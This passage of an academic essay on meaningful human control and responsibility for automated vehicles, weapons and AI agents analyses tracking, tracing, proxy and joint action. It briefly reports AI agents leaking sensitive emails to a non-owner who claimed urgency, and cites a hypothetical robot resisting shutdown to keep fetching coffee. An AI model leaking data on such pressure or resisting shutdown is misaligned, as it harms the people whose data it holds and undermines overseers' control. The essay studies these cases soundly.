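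A defender could avoid the conclusion by rejecting agent-neutral theories, but those theories have many supporters. Returning to motivating reasons would also avoid it, since each person has her own, but the defender would lose the support of the theories of responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the second premise and use the tracing condition alone to determine who is responsible.

Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda are tied to roles. The commitment is in this agenda because the research head supervises these students, even though perhaps everyone has some reason to want students well taught. An agent that tracks the commitment is therefore tracking her reasons in particular. They accept that this limits their account to cases in which someone holds such a role. The reply works for a single supervisor, but two people who jointly supervise a student have the same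 role and the same reason, so tracking that reason doesn't single out either of them. Veluwenkamp's own solution is safer. It uses tracking to judge whether a system responded to the right things, and requires other evidence to establish who acted and who must answer for it.

### The commander who misuses a weapon

Suppose a commander knowingly orders an autonomous weapon to attack a crowded market. The weapon attacks, but it would have held its fire if he had cancelled the order. Most people would say he was in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to agree, since they accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals.

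But they also require the system to respond to the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The most relevant reason here is that the market is full of civilians, and the attack went ahead anyway. If tracking means following normative reasons, the weapon failed the condition, and the commander can use his own wickedness as an excuse by pleading that the weapon was not under meaningful human control. If tracking instead means following motivating reasons, he was in control, but by the same standard the addict controls his drug-taking.

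Treating tracking as a capacity solves this problem. As Veluwenkamp summarises it, Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness condition requires a person to act on the relevant reasons in some circumstances, not in all of them. The commander knew about the civilians, and he would have called off the attack if his own troops had been in the market. Unlike an addict with an irresistible desire, he was able to respond to reasons for holding back, but he chose not to. The weapon would have carried out a better decision just as accurately.

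On this reading, a weapon that can't recognise markets is under worse control than the commander's weapon, even when the officer using it has ordered it not to attack them.

### Whether tracking rules out deviance

Like the sensitivity condition, tracking is about what would have happened if things had been different. Sensitivity requires that if one agent's intention had been different, the behaviour would have differed to match. But tracking concerns facts and reasons, and the reasons may be other people's. A car that goes wherever the woman tells it to, including into a flooded underpass, is sensitive to her intention but doesn't track the facts. John's car responds to the wreck and the law but not to his intention.

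Tracking does exclude the simplest kind of deviance, in which the result matches the intention by luck. The nephew's car would have killed whoever was crossing the road. Similarly, suppose a user tells an AI agent to delete an old folder, and the agent misreads her instruction and deletes the third folder in the list, which happens to be the one she meant. Her instruction caused the right folder to be deleted, but the agent would have deleted the third folder even if she had meant the fourth.

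A causal path from intention to result can be non-deviant without tracking reasons. Suppose a man sets a plug-in timer to turn on a heater at six the next morning and goes away for the night. The heater comes on and warms the house. He has warmed his house intentionally, and by a non-deviant route, but the timer does not track reasons. If the night had turned hot, or he had changed his mind and couldn't reach the timer, the heater would still have come on at six. A defender of tracking could say that the relevant system includes the man, who set the timer for a good reason. But that shows only that he was responsive to reasons when he set it. After that, nothing in the arrangement could respond to a new reason, yet warming the house was still his action.

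Tracking can also hold when the path is deviant. Suppose the research head has written in her agenda that students come first, and the secretary agent ignores the line. An assistant who knows how much she cares about her students secretly goes through the agent's refusals every evening and reverses the ones she would regret. If she cared less, he would reverse fewer. Her diary therefore varies with her reasons as the tracking condition requires, and when she inspects the week she finds nothing wrong. But the line in her agenda has no effect on the diary. As with the neurophysiologist, another agent reads her intention and decides to carry it out. She did not steer those decisions, although they came out as she wished.

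Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that Nozick's conditionals apply to a particular method. Nozick added this restriction to handle cases like the following. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill, her family would keep him away and tell her that he was fine, so she would still believe it. She nevertheless knows that he is well, because the relevant method is the one she used, which was looking at him. Similarly, if the relevant method is the agent's software, the research head's system fails the tracking condition, because the software on its own would have refused the students anyway.

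This answer gives the right verdict by leaving the assistant out of the system, but the conditionals give no reason to exclude him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the "system" to include the people and institutions around the machine. If the assistant is part of the system, the whole system tracks her reasons even though the path is still deviant. To exclude him, a judge must already have decided that the path through him is the wrong sort, which the test was supposed to establish.

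| Case | Would it have responded to changed reasons? | Was the path sound? |
|---|---|---|
| The nephew and his uncle | No | No |
| The heater on a timer | No | Yes |
| The secretary agent that the assistant corrects | Yes | No |
| A secretary agent that follows the agenda itself | Yes | Yes |

All four combinations are possible, so tracking can't replace examining the causal path. Tracking is still good evidence that a match was more than luck, and its absence matters for responsibility. If the heater had set fire to a curtain, for example, it would matter that nothing in the arrangement could respond to the danger.

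### Measuring tracking in automated vehicles

Most attempts to measure tracking are recent. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that the proximity scale remained abstract and that an earlier method for scoring automated cars covered the tracing condition rather than tracking.

Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, come closest to testing the conditionals directly. They study vision-language models, AI models that take in pictures as well as text. The model has to recommend whether a car should overtake a cyclist on a narrow road with a double solid line or stay behind. It answers once without any stated human reasons and once with reasons such as safety and fairness added to its instructions:

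decision without reasons = f(scene, instructions)

decision with reasons = f(scene, instructions + reasons)

Since the scene and the model are the same, a consistent difference between the answers shows that the reasons affected them. The researchers also vary the scene, for example by changing how soon an oncoming car will arrive or how long the car has been stuck behind the cyclist. Comparing answers is better than reading the model's explanations, which may be rationalisations. A model that writes that it stayed back for the cyclist's safety might have stayed back even without that reason.

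Adding the reasons significantly shifted the models' decisions towards what human experts recommended, but the models responded more to some features of the scene than to others. The agreement with experts is somewhat weaker evidence because the researchers had first selected the model and prompting method that agreed with the experts best. The study also used the experts' advice as a proxy for the relevant reasons, so it doesn't show whether a model would follow the wishes of the person in the car.

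*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 24 people overtook slower traffic while the automation held the speed at 50 km/h and helped to steer. In one mode, driver and automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the automation gave way whenever the driver applied enough force. On every automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Afterwards the drivers rated statements such as that the car had understood their intentions. The more a driver and the automation had worked against each other on the wheel, the less understood the driver felt.

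Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, describes the same experiment. Of the fifteen predicted links it lists between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings, the data confirmed only this one. Another was the reverse of what was predicted, as slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control.

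The automation followed a path that the researchers had recorded, so it did not infer anyone's intentions. The ratings probably measured how well the recorded path and the feel of the wheel happened to suit each driver, and they can't have measured whether the automation tracked the drivers' reasons. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, since the participants were few, young and all from one university.

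Suryana also analysed interviews with people who used Tesla's Autopilot and its Full Self-Driving Beta on real roads. By their accounts, the cars only partly met expectations of safety. Blind-spot monitoring met them more consistently than collision warnings and emergency braking did. Suryana concludes that driving data can capture some aspects of tracking but can't establish tracing.

Investigators of an AI agent can often run the task again, an advantage over investigators of a crash. To find out whether the secretary agent followed the research head's commitment to her students, they could give a copy of it the same week's mail with and without that line in the agenda, several times each. If the copy turned away about eight of the ten students either way, the agent was not tracking the commitment. Nobody would be correcting the copy in the evenings, so the rerun would also reveal the assistant's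 part in the original results.

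## Whether a human understands and answers for the system: the tracing condition

The tracing condition concerns whether the research head or anybody else knew how the secretary agent might treat her students, and whether they expected to answer for it. Rerunning a week of mail can show whether the agent followed her reasons, but it can't settle either of these points. The condition grew out of a puzzle about people who lose control of themselves.

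### The drunk driver

*Truth About Tracing* gives a standard version of the puzzle. Dan gets drunk at a surprise party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are impaired. At that moment he lacks whatever control moral responsibility requires. But nobody excuses him, because he had control over whether to get drunk. His responsibility for the crash traces back to the party.

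The same reasoning can clear a driver. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that responsibility would not trace back to him if someone had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes.

Tracing is harder to defend when the earlier moment was long ago. Suppose the office worker got into the habit of clicking through pop-up warnings as a student, long before software could spend her money. This year the habit leads her to approve a ticket she hasn't read. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argues that many cases where tracing seems to work conflict with the requirement that a responsible person knew enough. If that is right, we have to give up tracing, rethink what people need to know, or accept that they are responsible less often than we suppose.

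According to *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014), John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that responsibility can still be traced back if we describe the later conduct in the right way. As a student, the office worker couldn't have foreseen that she would buy a flight through an AI agent, but she could have foreseen that she would agree to something without reading it. That seems fair in her case, but a description can be too broad. Anyone who buys a computer can foresee that "something might go wrong" with it, and that isn't enough to make them responsible for whatever does.

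Matt King doubts that we need tracing at all. According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing* (2016), King argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains these cases. On this view, Dan was reckless when he drank because he risked a crash. An investigator would examine what Dan did at the party on either account.

### From one driver to many people and a machine

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine tracing with Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which requires people to have taken responsibility for the mechanism behind their decisions. According to *The Free Will Revolution*, someone who has done so and meets some further conditions can truly say "I did it my way". Ownership depends on a person's history. Two people may reason in exactly the same way, but if one does so because of brainwashing, that person doesn't own the mechanism.

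Unlike Dan's case, which involves one person at two times, an automated system involves many people and a mechanism that is partly a machine. Airliners, for example, carry collision avoidance systems that steer them away from other aircraft, and pilots normally defer to these systems in a split-second emergency. A pilot should check beforehand that the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and can't prevent a collision later, his responsibility traces back to the skipped check. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. Designers also have a duty not to make the user's check unreasonably hard.

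The tracing condition therefore requires at least one human, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who

1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects, given their role.

The first clause can require a person to know a lot. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off immediately, and whether an enemy could take over its software. Giving someone the job of knowing all this doesn't ensure that they do. The office worker has much less to learn about her booking agent, mainly what it can pay for, what it can't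 undo and what it tends to get wrong.

### When one side knows and the other side answers

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a situation in which nobody meets both clauses, even though nobody intends any misuse. Suppose a weapon mistakes ambulances for troop carriers when there is dust in the air. The programmers know this but don't feel responsible for how others use the weapon, because they assume the commanders will handle that. The commanders accept responsibility for every attack, but poor training has led them to overrate the software, and the weapon fires on an ambulance.

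The programmers satisfy the first clause of the tracing condition, and the commanders satisfy the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

This verdict fits poorly with the words "in a position to understand". The programmers don't feel responsible, but they may have been able to see that others would hold them responsible. *Replies* (Fischer and Ravizza 2000), in answering Alfred Mele, raises a similar question about Phil, who has come to believe that moral responsibility is a useful myth. If owning a mechanism requires believing that blame is fair, Phil escapes responsibility because of his philosophy. He doesn't escape it if he only has to be able to understand why others blame him, but by that standard the programmers also satisfy the second clause, and there is no gap. The gap remains only if they had good reason to think the matter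 wasn't up to them, for example because the army had assured them that every commander knew about the dust.

Programmers and commanders can't meet the condition by splitting its two clauses between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person to satisfy both at the same time, for the good reason that somebody must be both able and motivated to prevent harm. If a programmer warns a commander about the dust, the commander then meets both clauses alone. If nobody passes on the warning, the programmer's knowledge doesn't help the commander save the ambulance.

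The condition is harder to apply when no single person knows about the danger. Suppose one engineer knows that a car's camera fails in low sun, and another knows that its map lacks a new crossing. Each fault is harmless alone, because the car can fall back on the other source. Both engineers accept responsibility for their own part, but neither can foresee a crash at that crossing when the sun is low. They could cover the danger jointly if they had a procedure for combining known faults before release, but whoever reviewed the combined list could then understand the danger, so one person would meet the condition. The one-person requirement is therefore workable, as long as understanding a system can include relying on good summaries from other people.

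### What Tesla drivers said

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, looked for tracking and tracing in everyday supervision. They reanalysed 99 video interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, which Nordhoff had collected for other research. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The original set had 103 interviews, but the team left out four in German to avoid translation problems.

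For the tracing condition, the researchers treated the driver as the responsible human because Tesla assigns drivers that role. Under their criteria, which they derived from Tesla's instructions, drivers should know to stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, be able to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned using both hands and 13 mentioned one. Many were less watchful with Autopilot on highways than with FSD Beta, which they trusted less. Some rested a hand on the wheel or jiggled it just to satisfy the car's reminders. Nineteen said they kept control and responsibility, including one who expected that blaming Autopilot in court would fail. The researchers concluded that neither system was fully under meaningful human control.

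Two drivers made compatible remarks that bear directly on who is doing the driving. One stayed ready to correct the car because "technically there's someone else driving". The other said that if the car made a mistake, "I'm responsible for it."

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that they recruited drivers online, relied on their self-reports, and didn't design the interviews to test meaningful human control. The counts also include only people who raised a point, so the figure of 19 doesn't mean that the other 80 rejected responsibility. FSD has also changed. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an interview study with 17 users, describes its move from the Beta release, widely regarded as more error-prone, to a supervised phase.

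The criteria are a bigger problem. Drivers can know the rule about hands on the wheel without understanding what the car can do, and whether they follow it doesn't show whether they know that the car could miss a stationary lorry. Tracing also needs only one suitable human, who could be an engineer at Tesla, so drivers' lapses can't show that the condition failed. The interviews are better evidence of drivers' readiness to intervene than of tracing.

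Crash records support the worry about readiness. Of the 467 Tesla crashes that the American road safety agency NHTSA classified, 211 (45%) were frontal collisions with a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. The agency found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its design encouraged them to trust it. A design that leads drivers to overrate the car also makes it harder for them to meet the first clause of the tracing condition.

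### Who did it and who answers for it

Dan's case suggests that tracing shows only who is responsible for a behaviour, not whose action it is. If Dan drinks knowingly, he is responsible for the crash, and if somebody spikes his juice, that person is responsible. In both versions, Dan is driving and runs over the pedestrian. If he instead talks an equally drunk friend into driving and falls asleep in the back, some of the responsibility for the crash still traces to Dan, even though he didn't drive.

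The same reasoning applies to the swerve towards the cyclist. If the car's maker had warned the woman that it veers in strong side winds, and she had set off in a gale anyway, her responsibility would trace to pressing start. If the maker had known about the fault and not disclosed it, responsibility would trace to the maker. The car and the woman make exactly the same movements in both cases, so we can't use the difference in responsibility to determine who steered.

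Baum and colleagues also separate responsibility from fault. Suppose the research head wrote a careful agenda for her secretary agent and inspected its work, but a collaborator's confidential draft still got out through an exchange nobody could have foreseen. They hold that she owes the collaborator an answer. Building on Maximilian Kiener's work, they call this strict moral answerability, meaning that she owes her reasons whether or not she was at fault. She can justify her conduct by showing that she did nothing wrong, or admit a fault and offer an excuse. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

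The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The research head couldn't have stopped this particular leak, but she could take precautions against leaks, and she did so when she wrote the agenda. The reply works for her because she could also have decided not to use the agent. It is weaker for an employee whose boss insists on using the agent and writes the agenda.

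Several people can owe a full answer for the same harm. If the software ignored a sound agenda, its provider would have to answer, perhaps alongside the research head. Strict answerability would also help in the ambulance case, since the commander may owe the victims an answer even though nobody met the tracing condition. Strict answerability doesn't settle who should pay compensation. It also doesn't make the research head the sender of the draft, because she can owe an answer for a leak she neither deliberately caused nor foresaw.

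### Responsibility for another agent's action

Blomberg argues in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that a person can be responsible for what another agent freely does. If so, supervisors may be fully to blame for what a system does even when the system is itself an agent. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the partner of Omar, a violent man who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

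Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself:

1. A person can be responsible for a basic action, such as moving a finger or speaking.
2. If that action causes a result in roughly the way the person intended and foresaw, the person is responsible for the result too.
3. Stringer's finger causes the death in this way when he shoots, and his words do when he tells Omar.
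4. So he can be as blameworthy for the killing in one case as in the other.

Omar is also fully blameworthy, since blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided between them. But Blomberg distinguishes knowing who did it from knowing who is responsible, so he doesn't infer that Stringer killed Mouzone.

English and American criminal law generally treats Omar's free choice as breaking the link to Stringer. Blomberg accepts that this may be good legal policy, because courts can rarely be sure what someone like Stringer foresaw, but he rejects it as a moral principle. Another objection is that other people are too unpredictable for Stringer to control the result. Blomberg answers that foresight is what matters, and Stringer knows Omar well enough to foresee what he will do.

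In an office version, a man wants to ruin a colleague's holiday and knows that the company's booking software cancels foreign trips for anyone without a valid passport. He truthfully tells it that her passport has expired. The software cancels her trip, and he is to blame, whether or not the software counts as an agent.

Blomberg's argument is limited because he assumes, without defending it, that people can be responsible for results beyond their direct control. He also focuses on intended wrongs, while most supervisors intend no harm. He thinks that reckless or negligent people can also be responsible for what others do, though they are less blameworthy. This fits his view that the drunk driver deserves less blame than a murderer because he was reckless, not because his responsibility comes from an earlier act. On this view, someone who got drunk in order to run people over would be fully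 to blame.

### Does owning the mechanism make its output one's own?

A defender of tracing can object that these arguments treat the system as somebody else, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat it as part of the mechanism through which a person acts. On this view, if the mechanism is a person's own, so is what it produces. The woman has made the car her own by understanding it and accepting that she will have to answer for it, so its steering is hers too.

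The idea is plausible for a well-fitted prosthetic arm, which its owner uses to reach for a cup. It fails for a dog. An owner may know that her dog bites postmen and that the neighbours will blame her, which satisfies both clauses, but if the dog bites a postman, she hasn't bitten him. The idea also counts too many people as drivers of the car. A chief engineer who understands the software and accepts responsibility for it meets the condition for every car that runs it, but she isn't driving those thousands of cars.

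People can also act without owning the mechanism. Phil, for example, raises his own arm whatever he thinks of moral responsibility. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer uses ownership to explain why Professor Plum isn't responsible for his decision when neuroscientists directly manipulate his reasoning. This leaves open whether Plum made the decision. Buckareff denies that he did, but because the neuroscientists guided his deliberation, not because of anything Plum believed about blame.

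The defender could say that a mechanism's output is a person's own only if her intention works through the mechanism and she guides it as it runs. This would exclude the dog and the engineer's thousands of cars but still include the prosthetic arm. But then whose action it is depends on the causal path and the guidance, and her willingness to take the blame makes no difference.

Tracing can still lead a judge to an action, though often not the one in dispute. Dan's crash traces back to his drinking, and the swerve may trace back to the woman pressing start or to an engineer releasing faulty software. Each of these is clearly a person's action, and it may be all a judge needs to assign blame.

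## Whose action it is: the human's, the machine's, a joint action or no one's

A court could find that the woman is not to blame for the swerve, because the car's maker knew about the fault and hid it, without settling whose action the swerve was. She may have swerved, using the car as her instrument. The car may have swerved, either as her proxy or on its own account. The two may have done it together, or the larger system they form may have done it. Or the swerve may have been no one's action, even though it had causes and someone may have to answer for it.

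### The supervisor's own action

A man who loads a washing machine and presses start has washed his shirts, even though the machine did the work. On the instrument view, the same is true of a supervisor and her AI system. What the system does is her action if her intention led to the result in the right way and no other agent took over.

*An Agent or a Tool?* (2025) defends this view. It grants that people can describe AI systems as agents, but argues that a good description must also give a better account of what happened, especially when human agents are involved. In the case of the secretary agent that turned students away, "The agent refused him" leaves out the research head, who told it to decline minor requests. "She turned him away by using badly configured software" includes her and indicates what she could change.

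But supervised systems settle many things their users never considered. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that driverless taxis could never serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action on the way. It is odd to say that a rider made a lane change by means of the car when she had no view about it.

A defender can reply that this depends on the verb. The man washed his shirts but didn't scrub them. Verbs that name a result, such as "wash", require only a sound causal path. "Drive" and "steer" name a way of producing a result, so they also require guidance. The woman had guidance over the set speed but not over the lanes.

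This reply works, but it limits the instrument view to fairly broad descriptions, such as getting to the station.

### Acting through a proxy

A landlord who sells a house through an estate agent has still sold it. This is a proxy action, in which one party (the proxy) acts in the name and with the authority of another (the principal). *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) analyses it as two events. The principal first authorises the proxy, transferring a power the principal already has, and the proxy then carries out the action. The principal is the author of the result only if the proxy stays within the limits of that power.

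Garcia-Godinez builds on Kirk Ludwig, who holds that principal and proxy each contribute to the action both causally and constitutively. For example, a company helps to cause its spokesperson's words by briefing her, and makes them count as its announcement by authorising her. Ludwig adds that other people must be able to recognise who is the principal and who is the proxy.

Proxy action fits some supervised tasks much better than others. People can buy, decline or announce things through somebody else, because others accept the proxy's word as the principal's, but they can't swim or drive that way. So the office worker's ticket and the research head's refusals could be cases of proxy action, but steering the car could not. Most crimes don't qualify either, because people can't pass on authority they lack. On Garcia-Godinez's account, a man who orders a killing has therefore not killed by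 proxy.

It is doubtful that an AI system can be a proxy. Garcia-Godinez holds that proxies are autonomous agents, not instruments, and that they take on an obligation by accepting the role. A dog can't be its owner's proxy because the owner can't authorise it to do anything. Likewise, even if the booking agent books flights well, it can't be a proxy if it can't accept an obligation.

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, raise a legal version of this doubt. American agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Under that law, an agent also owes the principal loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called a request urgent. The threat of liability also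 cannot deter an AI agent, because it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

Garcia-Godinez denies that a proxy must act in the principal's best interest, so software that doesn't might still count as a proxy in the philosophers' sense. The software also never accepted the role, which is a more serious problem for the proxy view. A defender could say that acceptance hardly matters as long as the airline and the bank treat the purchase as the office worker's. But a vending machine's sales are also its owner's by convention, and nobody supposes that the machine accepted a role. If a similar convention covers the ticket, the instrument view already explains why the purchase is hers.

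The idea of a limited power is still useful. In one of Garcia-Godinez's examples, a company authorises a spokesperson to announce a new policy without fixing the words, and she uses derogatory language. The company announced the policy, but it may not be the author of the insults. Suppose the office worker sets a limit of £300 and gets a ticket for £450. A human assistant who bought it would have exceeded their authority and would be the author of the purchase. If software bought it, and software can't be an author, the purchase may have no author.

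### Acting together

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) grants that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency, but denies that they act independently of human beings. Humans initiate, supervise and manage what these machines do, so Nyholm treats the machines' actions as part of a human–robot collaboration. The car may do most of the driving while a person sets the goal.

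One can accept that machines have this supervised kind of agency and still deny that they collaborate. Collaboration seems to need something from both sides, and supervision alone doesn't show that this is present, because a person using a complicated instrument also initiates and manages what it does. To decide whether the human is collaborating with the machine or using it as an instrument, we need to know what acting together requires.

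Mattei (2025), in *Joint Guidance*, adapts the climber's case to two people. Alice and Bob have linked their harnesses and agreed to lean back and descend a cliff together on the count of three. At "three", anxiety overwhelms them both and they faint. Their bodies slump into the correct position, the harnesses engage and they descend in synchrony, as planned. Their shared intention caused the descent, and the descent matched the intention, but their descent was not a joint action. Mattei concludes that joint action needs joint guidance, the participants' capacity to steer the shared activity as it unfolds.

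An obvious objection is that each climber lost control of his or her own body, so a lack of individual guidance explains the failure. Mattei replies that standard theories of joint action don't say whether every participant must stay in control. That criticism is fair, but the example would be stronger if both people kept control. Suppose two removal men are carrying a table through a doorway. One steers too far left and the other too far right, and the table goes through only because their errors happen to cancel, as the errors of the driver and the lane-keeping system did. Each man controls his own end throughout, but they fail to adjust to each other, and only a joint condition captures that failure.

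Mattei describes task co-representation as one of two components of joint guidance. Each participant represents both people's tasks and how they fit together towards a shared goal. Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which a person presses a left key for red and a right key for green. The person responds faster when the colour appears on the same side as the correct key, although its position is irrelevant. The same effect appears when two people divide the task and each responds to only one colour. Mattei takes this to show that each person also represents the other's task.

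People do this even with competitors, so Mattei adds a further condition, a sense of commitment. When someone notices that another person is relying on her contribution, she becomes more motivated to make it and readier to accept correction. This doesn't require a promise, and Mattei cites evidence of the same mechanism in infants and other animals. An AI agent therefore doesn't fail this condition merely because it can't sign a contract.

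Current AI agents plausibly have something like co-representation, though not all supervised systems do. A lane-keeping system that adds its correction to the driver's doesn't need to represent the driver's task. A booking agent's plan can include a step at which the user approves the fare and a prediction that the user will reject an early flight. Chai and Railton describe growing efforts to build systems that infer other agents' beliefs and preferences from their choices. Mattei's definition refers to shared motor plans, so applying it to software that makes no movements means accepting a shared task plan as a substitute. The supervisor must also represent the system's task, and a driver who has lost track of what the automation is doing doesn't represent it correctly.

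Commitment is harder to find. People can feel committed to robots, according to research that Mattei cites, but this doesn't show that the robots are committed to them. An agent that works until the flight is booked may look committed. One test would be to compare how it behaves when the office worker is relying on it with how it behaves when the worker requests the same task out of curiosity. Even if its behavior differed, it might only be responding to urgent wording. The agents that gave away the emails responded to urgency from somebody who wasn't their owner, which a committed partner wouldn't do.

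Mattei also doubts that artificial systems truly feel committed. He tentatively suggests that a person working with one may perform an "extended individual action", in which her own guidance extends to the robot's activities. This lies somewhere between using a tool and acting with a partner. The label suits a supervisor who follows the agent's plan and redirects it, but it doesn't cover a swerve she had no time to correct, because she didn't guide it. Nyholm's word "collaboration" reasonably describes how people and machines divide the work, but on present evidence this collaboration doesn't amount to a joint action in Mattei's sense.

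### The system's own action

If the system steered and the supervisor didn't, perhaps the action was the system's. For that, the system would need something that plays the role of an intention and would have to guide its behaviour in line with it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in a way that researchers can test through behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if another action would be just as good for the agent, provided the outcome were guaranteed under that other action. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, foreseeing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still have reason to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway,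 so he doesn't intend its destruction.

The same reasoning applies to the swerve. Suppose the software gives 5 points for missing a pothole, subtracts 1 for swerving, and fails to recognise the cyclist. Its options score as follows:

- swerve and miss the pothole: 5 − 1 = 4;
- stay in the lane and hit the pothole: 0;
- stay in the lane, with a guarantee of missing the pothole anyway: 5;
- stay in the lane, with a guarantee of ending up near the cyclist anyway: 0.

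If the car were guaranteed to miss the pothole either way, staying would be at least as good as swerving, so the car intended to miss the pothole. Guaranteeing that it would approach the cyclist wouldn't change the comparison, so it didn't intend to approach him. Ward and colleagues refine the definition for agents that act for several reasons or under uncertainty, but the basic comparison stays the same. The comparison also identifies intermediate goals. For example, a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off because it couldn't otherwise fetch the coffee intends to stay on.

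This answers part of the challenge from *An Agent or a Tool?*, because ascribing an intention to the system now predicts how it would behave if the outcome were already certain. But Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentional action. A system could choose a manoeuvre to bring about an outcome and then reach that outcome by luck. Calling the manoeuvre the system's action also requires evidence that the system guided it.

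Self-correction alone is not enough evidence of agency, as the runner's sweating shows. Chai and Railton suggest a richer set of capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, assigning expected values to options, choosing between them, planning and monitoring sequences of behaviour, learning from feedback, and doing all this with some independence. Sweat glands have hardly any of these, while a booking agent that finds a fare has been cancelled and makes a new plan has most of them, at least to some degree. Chai and Railton would give even a robot vacuum cleaner "some title" to agency, so long as people attend to its limits.

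The fact that people mostly set the system's goals doesn't rule out the system's acting, since a taxi driver goes where the passenger asks and still does the driving. But the driver took the job for his own reasons and could have refused the fare, so the software's agency is much thinner than his. "The car changed lanes" can be literally true, because the car's goals and corrections explain the movement, without implying that the car has a point of view or deserves blame. It is unclear whether agency this thin matters for Bishop's feedback condition, which concerns signals that return to someone's central mental processes.

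### A larger system made of both

Aguilar suggests that, when there is an intermediary, we could instead attribute the action to a larger system that contains both parties. This is attractive when their work is too entangled to divide, but we would need a way to tell a real combined agent from two things that merely interact.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose calling a group a collective agent when treating it as a single rational agent successfully predicts its behaviour, even when someone intervenes. If we change something in the detailed model of the members, there must be a corresponding change to the simple model with one agent that still correctly predicts the group's behaviour.

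Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a learning program with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" scores highly, while the critic is trained to predict the true reward accurately. Neither part directly maximises the true reward. They prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent correctly represents a simple one-step version of the whole program.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent. With median voting, the total prediction error was 0.142, against 1.248 for a baseline that ignored the changes. With a "random dictator" rule, the error was 5.077, worse than the baseline's 4.645. Whether it helps to treat a group of citizens as one agent can therefore depend on how they reach decisions.

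An investigator could try this with the office worker and her booking agent by writing down one set of preferences for the pair, such as a cheap flight that lands before noon, and checking whether it predicts their bookings when fares change. If the bookings depend mostly on whether the office worker happened to look at her screen, the pair resembles the random dictator.

Predictive success is a weak test of agency, though. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that people might intuitively regard a market of buyers and sellers, or insects and the flowers they pollinate, as collective agents. They don't claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is sufficient for agency. A market may behave as if it had a goal without acting in the sense relevant to whose action something is.

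Organisations are a better precedent. Garcia-Godinez thinks of group agents as structured wholes whose members act in particular roles, and a company can have policies that none of its employees would choose alone. After months of working with a written agenda and rules for referring matters back, the research head and her secretary agent somewhat resemble a small office, while the woman and her car do not after twenty minutes of a trip. Even for the office, attributing an action to the group usually leaves open which member decided on it. A student turned away by "the office" will still want to know whether the research head or the software made the decision.

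### No one's action

On Frankfurt's account, behaviour can be purposive without being anyone's action, and Mattei's example of the climbers shows that even a planned, well-coordinated event can be no one's action. A supervised event is no one's action when no person brought it about intentionally or guided it, and the system either isn't an agent or didn't aim at it.

The secretary agent's bias against students is a good candidate for a pattern that is no one's action, even if each refusal was someone's. The agent declined each request because the slot was taken or the topic seemed minor. If accepting a particular request would also have left students with most of the refusals, the agent would have been no more inclined to accept it, because its reason for declining would still have held. By Ward and colleagues' test, then, the agent didn't intend the pattern. The research head didn't intend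 it either, and she couldn't steer it because she hadn't noticed it.

Someone can be responsible for an event without being its author, so this verdict doesn't let supervisors escape responsibility by blaming their machines. A better objection is that it makes disowning things too easy. The woman could say that she never chose the middle lane, and the office worker could say that she never chose seat 14C. If they kept going this way, they could disown everything they brought about. The reply depends on whether they are redescribing the same event or picking out a different one.

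### Several verdicts on one episode

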